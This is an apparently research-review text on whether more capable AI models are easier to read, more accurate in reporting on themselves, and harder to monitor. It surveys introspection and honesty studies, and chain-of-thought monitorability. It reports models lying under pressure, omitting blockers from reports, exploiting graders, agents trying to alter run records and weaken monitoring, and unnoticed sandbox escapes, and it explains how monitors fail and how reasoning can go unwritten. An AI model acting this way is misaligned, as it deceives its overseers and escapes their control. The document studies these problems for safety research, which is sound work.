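Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the team couldn't preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as a challenge.

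The bigger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of comparable capability. To match an ordinary model trained with 10^25 operations, a sparse model would need 10^27 to 10^28. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build interpretable frontier models this way, and they expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous even if such models could be built.

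The researchers see more promise in using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small converters that translated activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. Both models had only four layers. Training a paired sparse model only on a narrow, important behaviour such as deception might be feasible for larger models, but this is still a proposal.

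### What the price depends on

In both designs, larger models did better on the chosen measures of interpretability, so scaling doesn't necessarily make a model less readable. How much a design gives up for interpretability seems to depend on how much of the computation has to be readable. Guide Labs gave up little because it left the network's computation unconstrained and broke only the result into readable parts. OpenAI constrained every weight and gave up a great deal. Two designs are too few to establish a rule, and there may be a way to make the earlier steps readable while giving up less.

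For now, only the concept module has low enough overhead for a developer to consider using it in a large model, and nobody has shown that it helps people catch a model misbehaving. Researchers could test this by training two versions of a model on the same data, one with the module and one without, and giving both the same reinforcement learning. They could then plant hidden behaviours in each, as in the auditing games, and see whether auditors find more of them with the concept breakdown.

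## Do more capable models report on themselves more accurately?

Asking a model about itself takes far less work than tracing its activations. Suppose a user questions an AI agent about a faulty program the agent has just repaired. To estimate how likely the repair is to work, the agent has to judge what it does and doesn't know. To explain why it rewrote one function and left another alone, it needs some access to its own workings. To say truthfully whether it ran every required test, it mainly needs to be honest, because that information is already in its record of the session.

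The abilities behind accurate self-report don't have to improve together, and so far they haven't. Larger pretrained models have been better at judging what they know. Whether they have better access to their own workings depends heavily on the test. Among early 2025 models, those trained with more computing power lied more often under pressure.

### Knowing what one knows

A model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets only 70 of them right is poorly calibrated, because it is overconfident by 10 points. To score a whole test, researchers usually group the answers by confidence and average the gaps, counting each group by its size:

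calibration error = Σ (n(g) / N) · |accuracy(g) − confidence(g)|

Here n(g) is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. If the same model also gives 300 answers at 95% confidence and 279 are right, the gap in that group is 2 points. The overall error is then (100 × 10 + 300 × 2) / 400 = 4 points.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure, rewards higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

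The Brier score rewards being right more often as well as being well calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. The overconfident model, with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, scores 0.22, which is better because lower scores are better. This is why the link between calibration and capability in *Safetywashing* depended so heavily on the formula used to measure calibration.

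The best-known evidence that calibration improves with size comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which tested Anthropic's pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The paper treated the probability a model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question as its confidence, and this matched accuracy more closely in larger models. Larger models were also better at judging whether their own written answers were true. However, replacing one of the multiple-choice options with "none of the above" made calibration worse.

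Post-training can undo some of the improvement in calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback left a model's probabilities poorly calibrated, though a single adjustment that made them less extreme largely fixed the problem. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's average calibration error on exam questions rose from under 1 percentage point to about 7 after post-training. Post-training is now a major source of capability gains, so newer, more capable models won't necessarily be better calibrated.

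Most users never see a model's probabilities and can only ask how sure it is. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how likely they were to answer a question correctly, then had them answer it several times. The score for each question was:

1 − (estimated chance − actual share of right answers)²

The average was 0.759. A model that always estimated 50% would score at least 0.75, because that estimate can't be off by more than 50 percentage points. When the prompt revealed the correct answer, so that the models only had to predict whether they would give it, the average rose only to 0.789. Unreadable estimates may have counted as total misses, which could have lowered both averages somewhat. The averages combine models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show whether newer models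 did better.

One of Opus 4.7's mistakes involved a question about two men in a clothing shop, one of whom tried things on while the other stood and watched. Asked which man was uninterested in fashion, Opus 4.7 answered all five times that there wasn't enough information, but the correct answer in the key was the man who watched. Opus 4.7 had seen the key and reasoned that its own answer might lean towards "not enough information", but it still gave itself a 60% chance of matching the key.

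### Detecting an injected concept

To check a model's account of its inner workings, a researcher has to know what is happening inside the model. One way to know is to put something there, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did with Claude models, using a technique called concept injection.

Lindsey first asked a model to talk about a word such as "dust" and recorded its activations just before it answered. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern, v, that represents dust in particular. Lindsey then gave the model a different prompt, which explained that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. While the model processed this prompt and wrote its answer, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations a at one layer, multiplied by a strength s:

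new activations = a + s·v

The prompt doesn't mention dust, so the model can't get the answer from it. A run counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could have passed by noticing that it kept writing about dust and working out why.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs without an injection. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". So Opus 4.1 seems to have had some access to its internal state, though it failed in most runs. Even in successful runs, Lindsey could verify only that it had noticed something and named the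 concept. It may have made up any further details, such as the thought feeling intense or out of place.

The two most capable of the nine Claude models Lindsey compared, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. Among the other seven, success didn't closely follow capability. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from several generations with different training.

Post-training also had a large effect. Lindsey tested variants with the same pretraining as a released model but different post-training, which taught them not to refuse requests. Some of these variants raised many false alarms. Others did better than the released versions, a few of which were reluctant to take part in such exercises. Pretrained models without post-training generally raised many false alarms, and none scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted these. If two models of identical size can differ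 this much, a difference between two Claude releases could easily come from post-training.

### Why the tests on open models disagree

The effect of size is easier to study in open models because their sizes are known. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) tested three Llama models and three Gemma models with between 1 and 26 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an injection raised the score of "yes" by almost the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about the Moon being made of green cheese. A small model's answers to yes-or-no questions could therefore make it seem to detect injections when it had only become more likely to agree.

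To avoid this, they injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They also fine-tuned the Llama models on examples of the task and tested them again:

| Llama model | Best setting, before training (chance 20%) | Average over settings, before training (chance 10%) | Average over settings, after training (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
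| 3 billion | About 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | About 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Before training, larger models did better. The Gemma models showed a similar trend in a second task, which was to pick the more strongly altered of two sentences. Their best scores on abstract concepts rose with model size, from about 85% to 90% and 95%. But these scores overstate typical performance, because each is the highest among many combinations of layer and strength. Averaged over all combinations, even the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat chance by less than 7 points.

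Training then reversed the order, and the smallest model ended up far ahead. Part of the reason may be that the training examples had injections only in layers 0 to 15, which covers all of the smallest model but only half of the largest. On the two-sentence task, which the training didn't include, the smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Finding the altered sentence may not take much introspection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a nine-sentence version of the test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published versions saved throughout pretraining. Early in pretraining, a linear probe on the activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about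 11% for guessing. The injection evidently changes the activations in a way that is easy to detect, and a model could learn to detect that change without being able to inspect anything else about its computation.

By the end of pretraining, OLMo's own answers were 89.6% accurate when Rubin and colleagues made the injection at layer 0, but only 37.7% accurate when they made it at layer 6 of the same model at the same strength. The result of comparing two model sizes could therefore depend heavily on which layer the researchers chose.

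*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no introspective ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. Ferrara also asked this after unaltered runs, so a model that always answered "yes" would do no better than chance. The study measured the probability that a model gives a higher detection score to an altered run than to an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

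The models' activations did contain the answer. In two of the models, a probe at the altered layer detected the change with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, and probes at deeper layers made no errors. Before fine-tuning, every readable answer from one of these two, Qwen2.5-7B, was that nothing had changed, though it tended to state lower confidence when something had. After fine-tuning for this task, it answered correctly in all 200 test runs.

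Ferrara's figure of 0.5007 is very precise, but all 11,216 pairs of runs behind it come from two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 pairs, and some models often failed to give a readable answer. None of the eight was close to the size of a frontier model.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection, this time to the positive results. In Lindsey's experiment, every run with an injection is also an unusual run, so a model could pass just by sensing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added runs with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed the original test, but they often reported an injected thought in these runs too. Even when they could also answer that the prompt was the cause, they couldn't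 tell the two situations apart.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. But they note that Llama 3.1 70B detected injections much more often than Lindsey's Claude models. If detection measured introspection, Llama, an open model from 2024, would rank above Claude Opus 4.1. However, failing the new test doesn't prove that a model lacks introspection, since it could notice a thought without knowing where the thought came from. A model that only sensed something odd also couldn't name the concept, as Lindsey required, although the injection itself might make the model say the name.

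Much of the disagreement arises because these tests measure different things. Hahami's and Ferrara's experiments both included Llama 3.1 8B. Under the best conditions, it could often find the altered sentence, but it gave no usable answer when either team asked whether anything had changed. These results are compatible because the model can find the altered sentence by comparing it with the others, whereas answering the yes-or-no question requires information about its normal state. Larger models seem better at the comparison, but there is much less evidence that they are better at the introspection overseers would want, such as noticing errors in their own reasoning without being prompted.

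### Predicting and explaining one's own choices

People are more likely to want a model to predict and explain its own behaviour than to detect an injected concept, which they rarely need it to do. A model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour is called self-modelling, and researchers can check the answers by running the model.

Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of self-modelling question, including whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer to a simple mathematics problem would stay the same if a misleading fact were inserted, but the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same wrong prediction.

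If a model's answers change for only 5% of the edits, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of the best such fixed guess:

skill = model's score − score of the best fixed guess

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147. That is low, but slightly less so than it looks, because the highest possible skill is 1 minus the fixed guess's score, which is below 1 whenever that guess scores above 0. Skill didn't consistently rise with capability. When predicting the effect of an edit, some smaller and mid-range models had more skill than several of the strongest.

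Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind improved average skill in three open models, and in three sizes of Qwen3 from 4 to 32 billion parameters. But the gains didn't depend on access to the model's own workings. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did, though another pair of models showed some advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The training may mostly have taught the models how language models in general respond to prompts.

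*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent advantage without any such training. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. One task was to predict the fifth word of an answer before writing it. The study used tasks on which different models tend to give different answers, so general knowledge about language models would help less than on Zeng's questions. The result suggests some private access, but perhaps only to the answer the model is about to give. A model can start computing an answer internally and report part of it without any access to how it got there.

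Model size and generation made little consistent difference here either. Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 55.8%, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, averaged 66.7%, though different developers post-trained the two models. Google's Flash 2.0, 2.5 and 3 scored 61.5%, 62.4% and 62.6%.

Explanations are harder to check than predictions, because nobody normally knows a model's true reasons. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Self-Interpretability* by training reasons into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models learned to choose between products on behalf of invented characters, each of whom weighs several attributes differently:

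value of a product = p(1)·x(1) + p(2)·x(2) + … + p(k)·x(k)

A character buying a washing machine might care a lot about noise and little about price. The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense, and the training examples contained only choices. When the researchers asked the models for the weights, the weights they reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with those implied by their choices. After the models were trained to explain such choices, the correlation rose to about 0.75 (from about 25% to 56% of variance explained), including for choices that this training hadn't covered. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team acknowledged that a model may have stored the weights as facts about itself, in which case it could report them without observing its decisions as it makes them.

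Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this method for what is probably the cleanest comparison of model sizes. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same choices, without training any of them to explain their choices. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those implied by their choices. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its new weights with some accuracy. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their actual choices.

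Even the largest model could act on its preferences well before it could describe them. In a separate training run, Atkinson and colleagues measured both abilities at two points:

| Training step | Choices match intended weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Over this period, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough for later layers to use. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which couldn't report its weights accurately after ordinary training. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only roughly the first quarter to half of its layers. Size therefore helped, but a smaller model could also report its weights once training had put the information in early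 layers. The adapters that let models describe their own activations also brought out an ability that size alone had not.

### Saying so honestly

A model may give a false answer even when it has the correct information. Many benchmarks can't detect this because they check only whether an answer is correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's belief and its statement separately. For example, a prompt might give the model a reason to say something false about whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers then ask about the same fact without any pressure, several times and in different ways, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Another model identifies the position each answer takes, and a program checks whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief.

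The true rate was 11.4%, which gives four possible combinations:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

Accuracy depends only on whether the model's belief is true, and honesty depends only on whether its statement matches that belief. In the last row, the model says something true but is still lying, because it believes the opposite.

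Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs but to contradict them more often. Training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

The scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty. The benchmark can't count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about the question, so larger models, which know more, have more opportunities to lie. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 50 of 100 questions and lies about 30 of them, while a larger one has beliefs on 90 and lies about 45. The larger model gets a lower honesty score (55% compared with 70%), even though it lies about a smaller share of its beliefs (50% compared with 60%). This effect might explain some of the negative correlation, but it doesn't make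 the result evidence that honesty improves with scale.

Post-training seems to matter more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lied in 33.4% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, although the two had practically the same pretraining loss in the figures that Anthropic's Kaplan released in December 2026. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were post-trained from the same pretrained model, lied in 53.5% and 42.9% of cases. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be quite different for newer models.

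When Ren and colleagues asked models afterwards whether they had lied, the models often admitted it. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to make such admissions routine in a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model is asked to list everything it was supposed to do, assess whether it did each thing, and mention any doubts. During training, a grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI's researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for reporting themselves and lets them keep what they gained from the offence.

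In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of violations it didn't confess to depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

In a second, more encouraging experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool, for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a coherent false account.

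A critic in the LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that explanation for current models but doubts that it will hold for more capable ones. Honesty would no longer be the easier option for a model that can predict which false statements will go unnoticed. If such a model reported no problems, checking the confession could be as hard as checking the original work. OpenAI tested only one model at small scale, so the experiment can't show whether confessions become more or less reliable as capability rises. Most of the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Training for honesty can't fix those cases, because the model has to know about a failure before it can confess it.

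A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, and MASK doesn't count omissions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", though a model that leaves out a missing file may be careless rather than deceptive. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could evidently report many of these obstacles when told to.

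## Do more capable models become harder to monitor?

Self-reports can reveal only the faults that a model knows about and reports honestly. Monitoring doesn't depend on either condition, because the observer judges a model by its actions and its reasoning text. The frontier models of late 2026 are harder to monitor than earlier ones in at least two ways. They can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they more often consider that they may be in a test. But on problems too long to solve without written reasoning, more capable models follow what they have written more closely, so the text does not always become less trustworthy as models improve.

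### Why reasoning text is worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down because of how transformers, the networks behind nearly all frontier models, move information. A transformer computes each token by passing activations up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

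Suppose a hypothetical model has 80 layers and needs 10 of them for each step of a calculation. If every step depends on the one before, the model can do eight steps before it runs out of layers. To do a ninth, it has to write down its intermediate result. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. People can usually understand that text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do, but this isn't guaranteed.

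Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and consider it less dependable than a necessity to do so. Training could weaken the propensity, and a model that knew someone was reading might override it.

For monitoring to work, the written reasoning must also influence the answer. If a model would give the same answer whatever its reasoning said, the reasoning is only an explanation of the answer and doesn't show how the model reached it.

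Models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. When developers reward only the final answer during reinforcement learning, they don't directly train the model to make its reasoning look innocent. But a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part silently, and some harmful actions take hardly any reasoning.

### Following an edited step

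In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. On many tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones. This suggested that as models grew, their written reasoning would become a poorer guide to how they reached their answers.

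However, the result depended partly on the measure. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports that Bentham and colleagues repeated the work on three model families in 2024. The measure compared a model's answers with and without reasoning text, and counted identical answers as a sign that the model didn't need the text. But a weak model that tends to choose option A whatever the question will also give identical answers. After Bentham and colleagues corrected for such habits, small models looked much less unfaithful, and the corrected measure tracked accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation.

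Very accurate models create a similar problem. If a model is right on 95% of questions without reasoning text and 97% with it, it must give the same correct answer both times on at least 92% of them, even if it relies on the text whenever it writes any.

Xin's own experiment uses a task where the correct state is known at every step. Four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model reads the starting arrangement and a list of 2 to 24 swaps, writes out the arrangement after each swap, and then gives the final one as its answer. Xin replaces the arrangement at one step with a wrong one and lets the model continue from there.

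Here is an example with four swaps. The letters are in the order of the boxes, and the edit at step 2 exchanges A and B:

| Step | Correct arrangement | Arrangement with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 4 | B D C A | **A D C B** |
| 3. Swap boxes 1 and 3 | C D B A | C D A B |
| 4. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | C D A B | C D B A |

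If the model answers C D B A, it continued from the edited text. If it answers C D A B, it ignored the edit and recovered the true arrangement some other way. Any other answer is a mistake. The answer always distinguishes the first two cases because every swap is reversible, so the two arrangements at step 2 must lead to different final answers.

Xin ran this test on 25 open models. The results for some of them show a clear rise with size in each family:

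| Model | Correct up to the point of the edit, when unedited | Follows the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (base) | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B (base) | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen3 14B (base) | 99.8% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 73% |

The post-trained Qwen3 models followed the edit 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and nearly 100% of the time at 14 billion. Capability on the task predicted how often a model followed the edit better than size did. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters followed the edit 85% of the time, as often as a Gemma model with 4 billion and more often than a Llama model with 8 billion. Across all 25 models, the correlation between getting the steps right and following the edit was 0.99.

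A correlation that high calls for caution, because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit either. The smallest Qwen3 base model recovered the true arrangement despite the edit in only 4% of runs and made some other mistake in 77%. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own unedited steps were correct up to the point of the edit. On those problems, the smallest Qwen3 models followed the edit 39% to 44% of the time, still far below the largest.

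Even this doesn't fully separate a model's reliance on what it has written from its skill at the task, because a model that starts correctly can still slip later. If it gets each swap right 95% of the time, it will complete twelve more without an error only 54% of the time. Some of the remaining rise with size could therefore come from larger models making fewer slips. It is safer to conclude that capable models of up to 14 billion parameters nearly always continue from what they have written, rather than from a correct version they have tracked without writing it down, which is what monitoring requires for this kind of task.

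Post-training made little difference in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, where base and post-trained versions differed by at most three percentage points on the problems they had started correctly. But Xin switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the experiment doesn't cover models that write long reasoning after extensive reinforcement learning, which are the ones developers most need to monitor.

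Other research has found that larger models recover better when someone inserts errors into mathematical reasoning. This need not contradict Xin's result, because the tasks differ. An arithmetic error usually conflicts with the question, which the model can still read, so it can recalculate. Correcting such an obvious error poses no problem for monitoring. To undo Xin's edit, however, the model would have to ignore the edited arrangement and redo every earlier swap without writing them out.

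### What models can do without writing

Xin also had the models answer without writing any steps. On problems with four or more swaps, the capable models were right 4.1% of the time on average, close to the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. On problems with two swaps, the accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 models rose with size, from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest.

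This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. If a model can do a task silently, the text is optional, and a larger model may give the right answer regardless of the text. The text is part of the computation when a task is too long to do silently, and a more capable model uses it more consistently. As models improve, they can do longer tasks silently. The text remains a good guide to the tasks they can't do silently, but there are fewer of them.

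凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

These times are estimates of difficulty and don't show how many steps Astra can do without writing them down. A student may take 40 minutes to find an idea that a model recognises immediately, and the solution may then take only three lines to write. A 40-minute maths problem may therefore involve less step-by-step work than a long list of box swaps. The rise still matters for monitoring, because a plan to misbehave might also need only one good idea and a few steps.

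OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the growth in silent reasoning to better pretraining and to some changes in architecture. The measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is the pretraining loss on a different scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. As perplexity falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

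A model's architecture can remove the limit that forces it to write. draganover notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that passes activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the hypothetical 80-layer model ran its layers four times, it could do 32 steps before writing anything instead of eight, with no additional parameters.

So model size isn't the only thing that can make monitoring harder. A developer can lower perplexity with a bigger model or with better data, and can add loops to a model of any size. The link also suggests that post-training alone might make a model more capable without adding much silent reasoning, though nobody seems to have tested this.

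A model that can reason silently may still write out its reasoning, which is why OpenAI calls the ability to reason silently an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Developers can also let models reason for longer, and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match the capability of a larger model that thinks briefly, and it is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. This is one of the few comparisons of model sizes that hold capability equal.

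Monitors that see only actions are also missing more escapes. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it hasn't named, reached 32%.

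Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% excludes those, so about 36 of every 100 runs were real attempts and 16 were unnoticed escapes. Only successful escapes can count as unnoticed, so part of the threefold increase may come from models that are better at escaping but no better at avoiding attention. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

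### Reinforcement learning and the decline in Astra

To see what training does to reasoning text, researchers need a score. Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

monitorability score = share of cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A common test adds a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer. When the model gives that answer, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 0, because it catches all the influenced answers but clears none of the others.

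In December 2025, when OpenAI published this study along with OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, the company found no meaningful loss from reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using. Other researchers had even seen monitorability improve early in such training, as a kind of free gift. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how dependable the gift is. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers, and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. The average changes in the score were:

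| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and progress then slowed or reversed. The first column probably overstates the early improvement slightly, because Xiong and colleagues took the highest score from several points in training, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, the type of task clearly mattered. When they trained on instruction-following tasks after all the others, the larger model's peak score rose from 0.542 to 0.639 and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.566.

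The models got steadily better at most tasks, but performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, and in some subjects the correlation was negative. When monitorability improved, responses also became more uniform and the models attended more to the prompt, but their answers did not depend more on the reasoning. A model can thus become more likely to mention a hint, which the hint test measures, without its answer depending more on its written reasoning, which Xin's test measures. It could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

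By the autumn of 2026, reports on new frontier models were less encouraging. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than for earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests. When Astra misbehaved, its reasoning contained less incriminating information. This is not a measure of how often Astra misbehaves. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

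The decline was partial. OpenAI reported that Astra agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of work inside the company, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, which also investigated, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* still predicts that monitoring models' reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now and is very likely to fail in its current use within a year.

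The decline can't be attributed to one cause, because Astra differs from earlier models in its pretraining, its reinforcement learning and, reportedly, its architecture. Newer models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows, an ability that OpenAI links to reinforcement learning and to training on model-written text.

### Training models to be monitorable

If ordinary training doesn't preserve monitorability, developers could train for it, most obviously by rewarding a model when a monitor approves of its reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding reasoning directly may make it a less faithful account of how the model decides. A model could learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor without changing its behavior.

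Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, instead trained models to report when something in the prompt had influenced them. They compared three methods. In the first, a copy of the model with extra guidance generated clear examples for the model to imitate. In the second, the guided copy scored the model's own attempts word by word. The third used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that openly connected the influence to the answer.

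They also found a weakness in the usual score. Say that a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with it. At least (80 − 20) / 80 = 75% of those answers in the second group must be due to the hint. The others might have occurred anyway. Now say that the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of the answers in that group. It may have caught anywhere between these two shares of the answers that the hint really caused:

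highest possible share = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%

lowest possible share = (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.75 = 47%

The first figure assumes that every detection was of an answer the hint caused. The second assumes that as many detections as possible were of answers the model would have given anyway. The usual score takes the higher figure, so an improvement in it doesn't prove that the monitor catches more of what matters. Fu and colleagues report both. These are their results on a scale of 0 to 100 for reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor:

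| Model | Higher score, before → after | Lower score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.9 → 83.8 | 69.4 → 83.1 |
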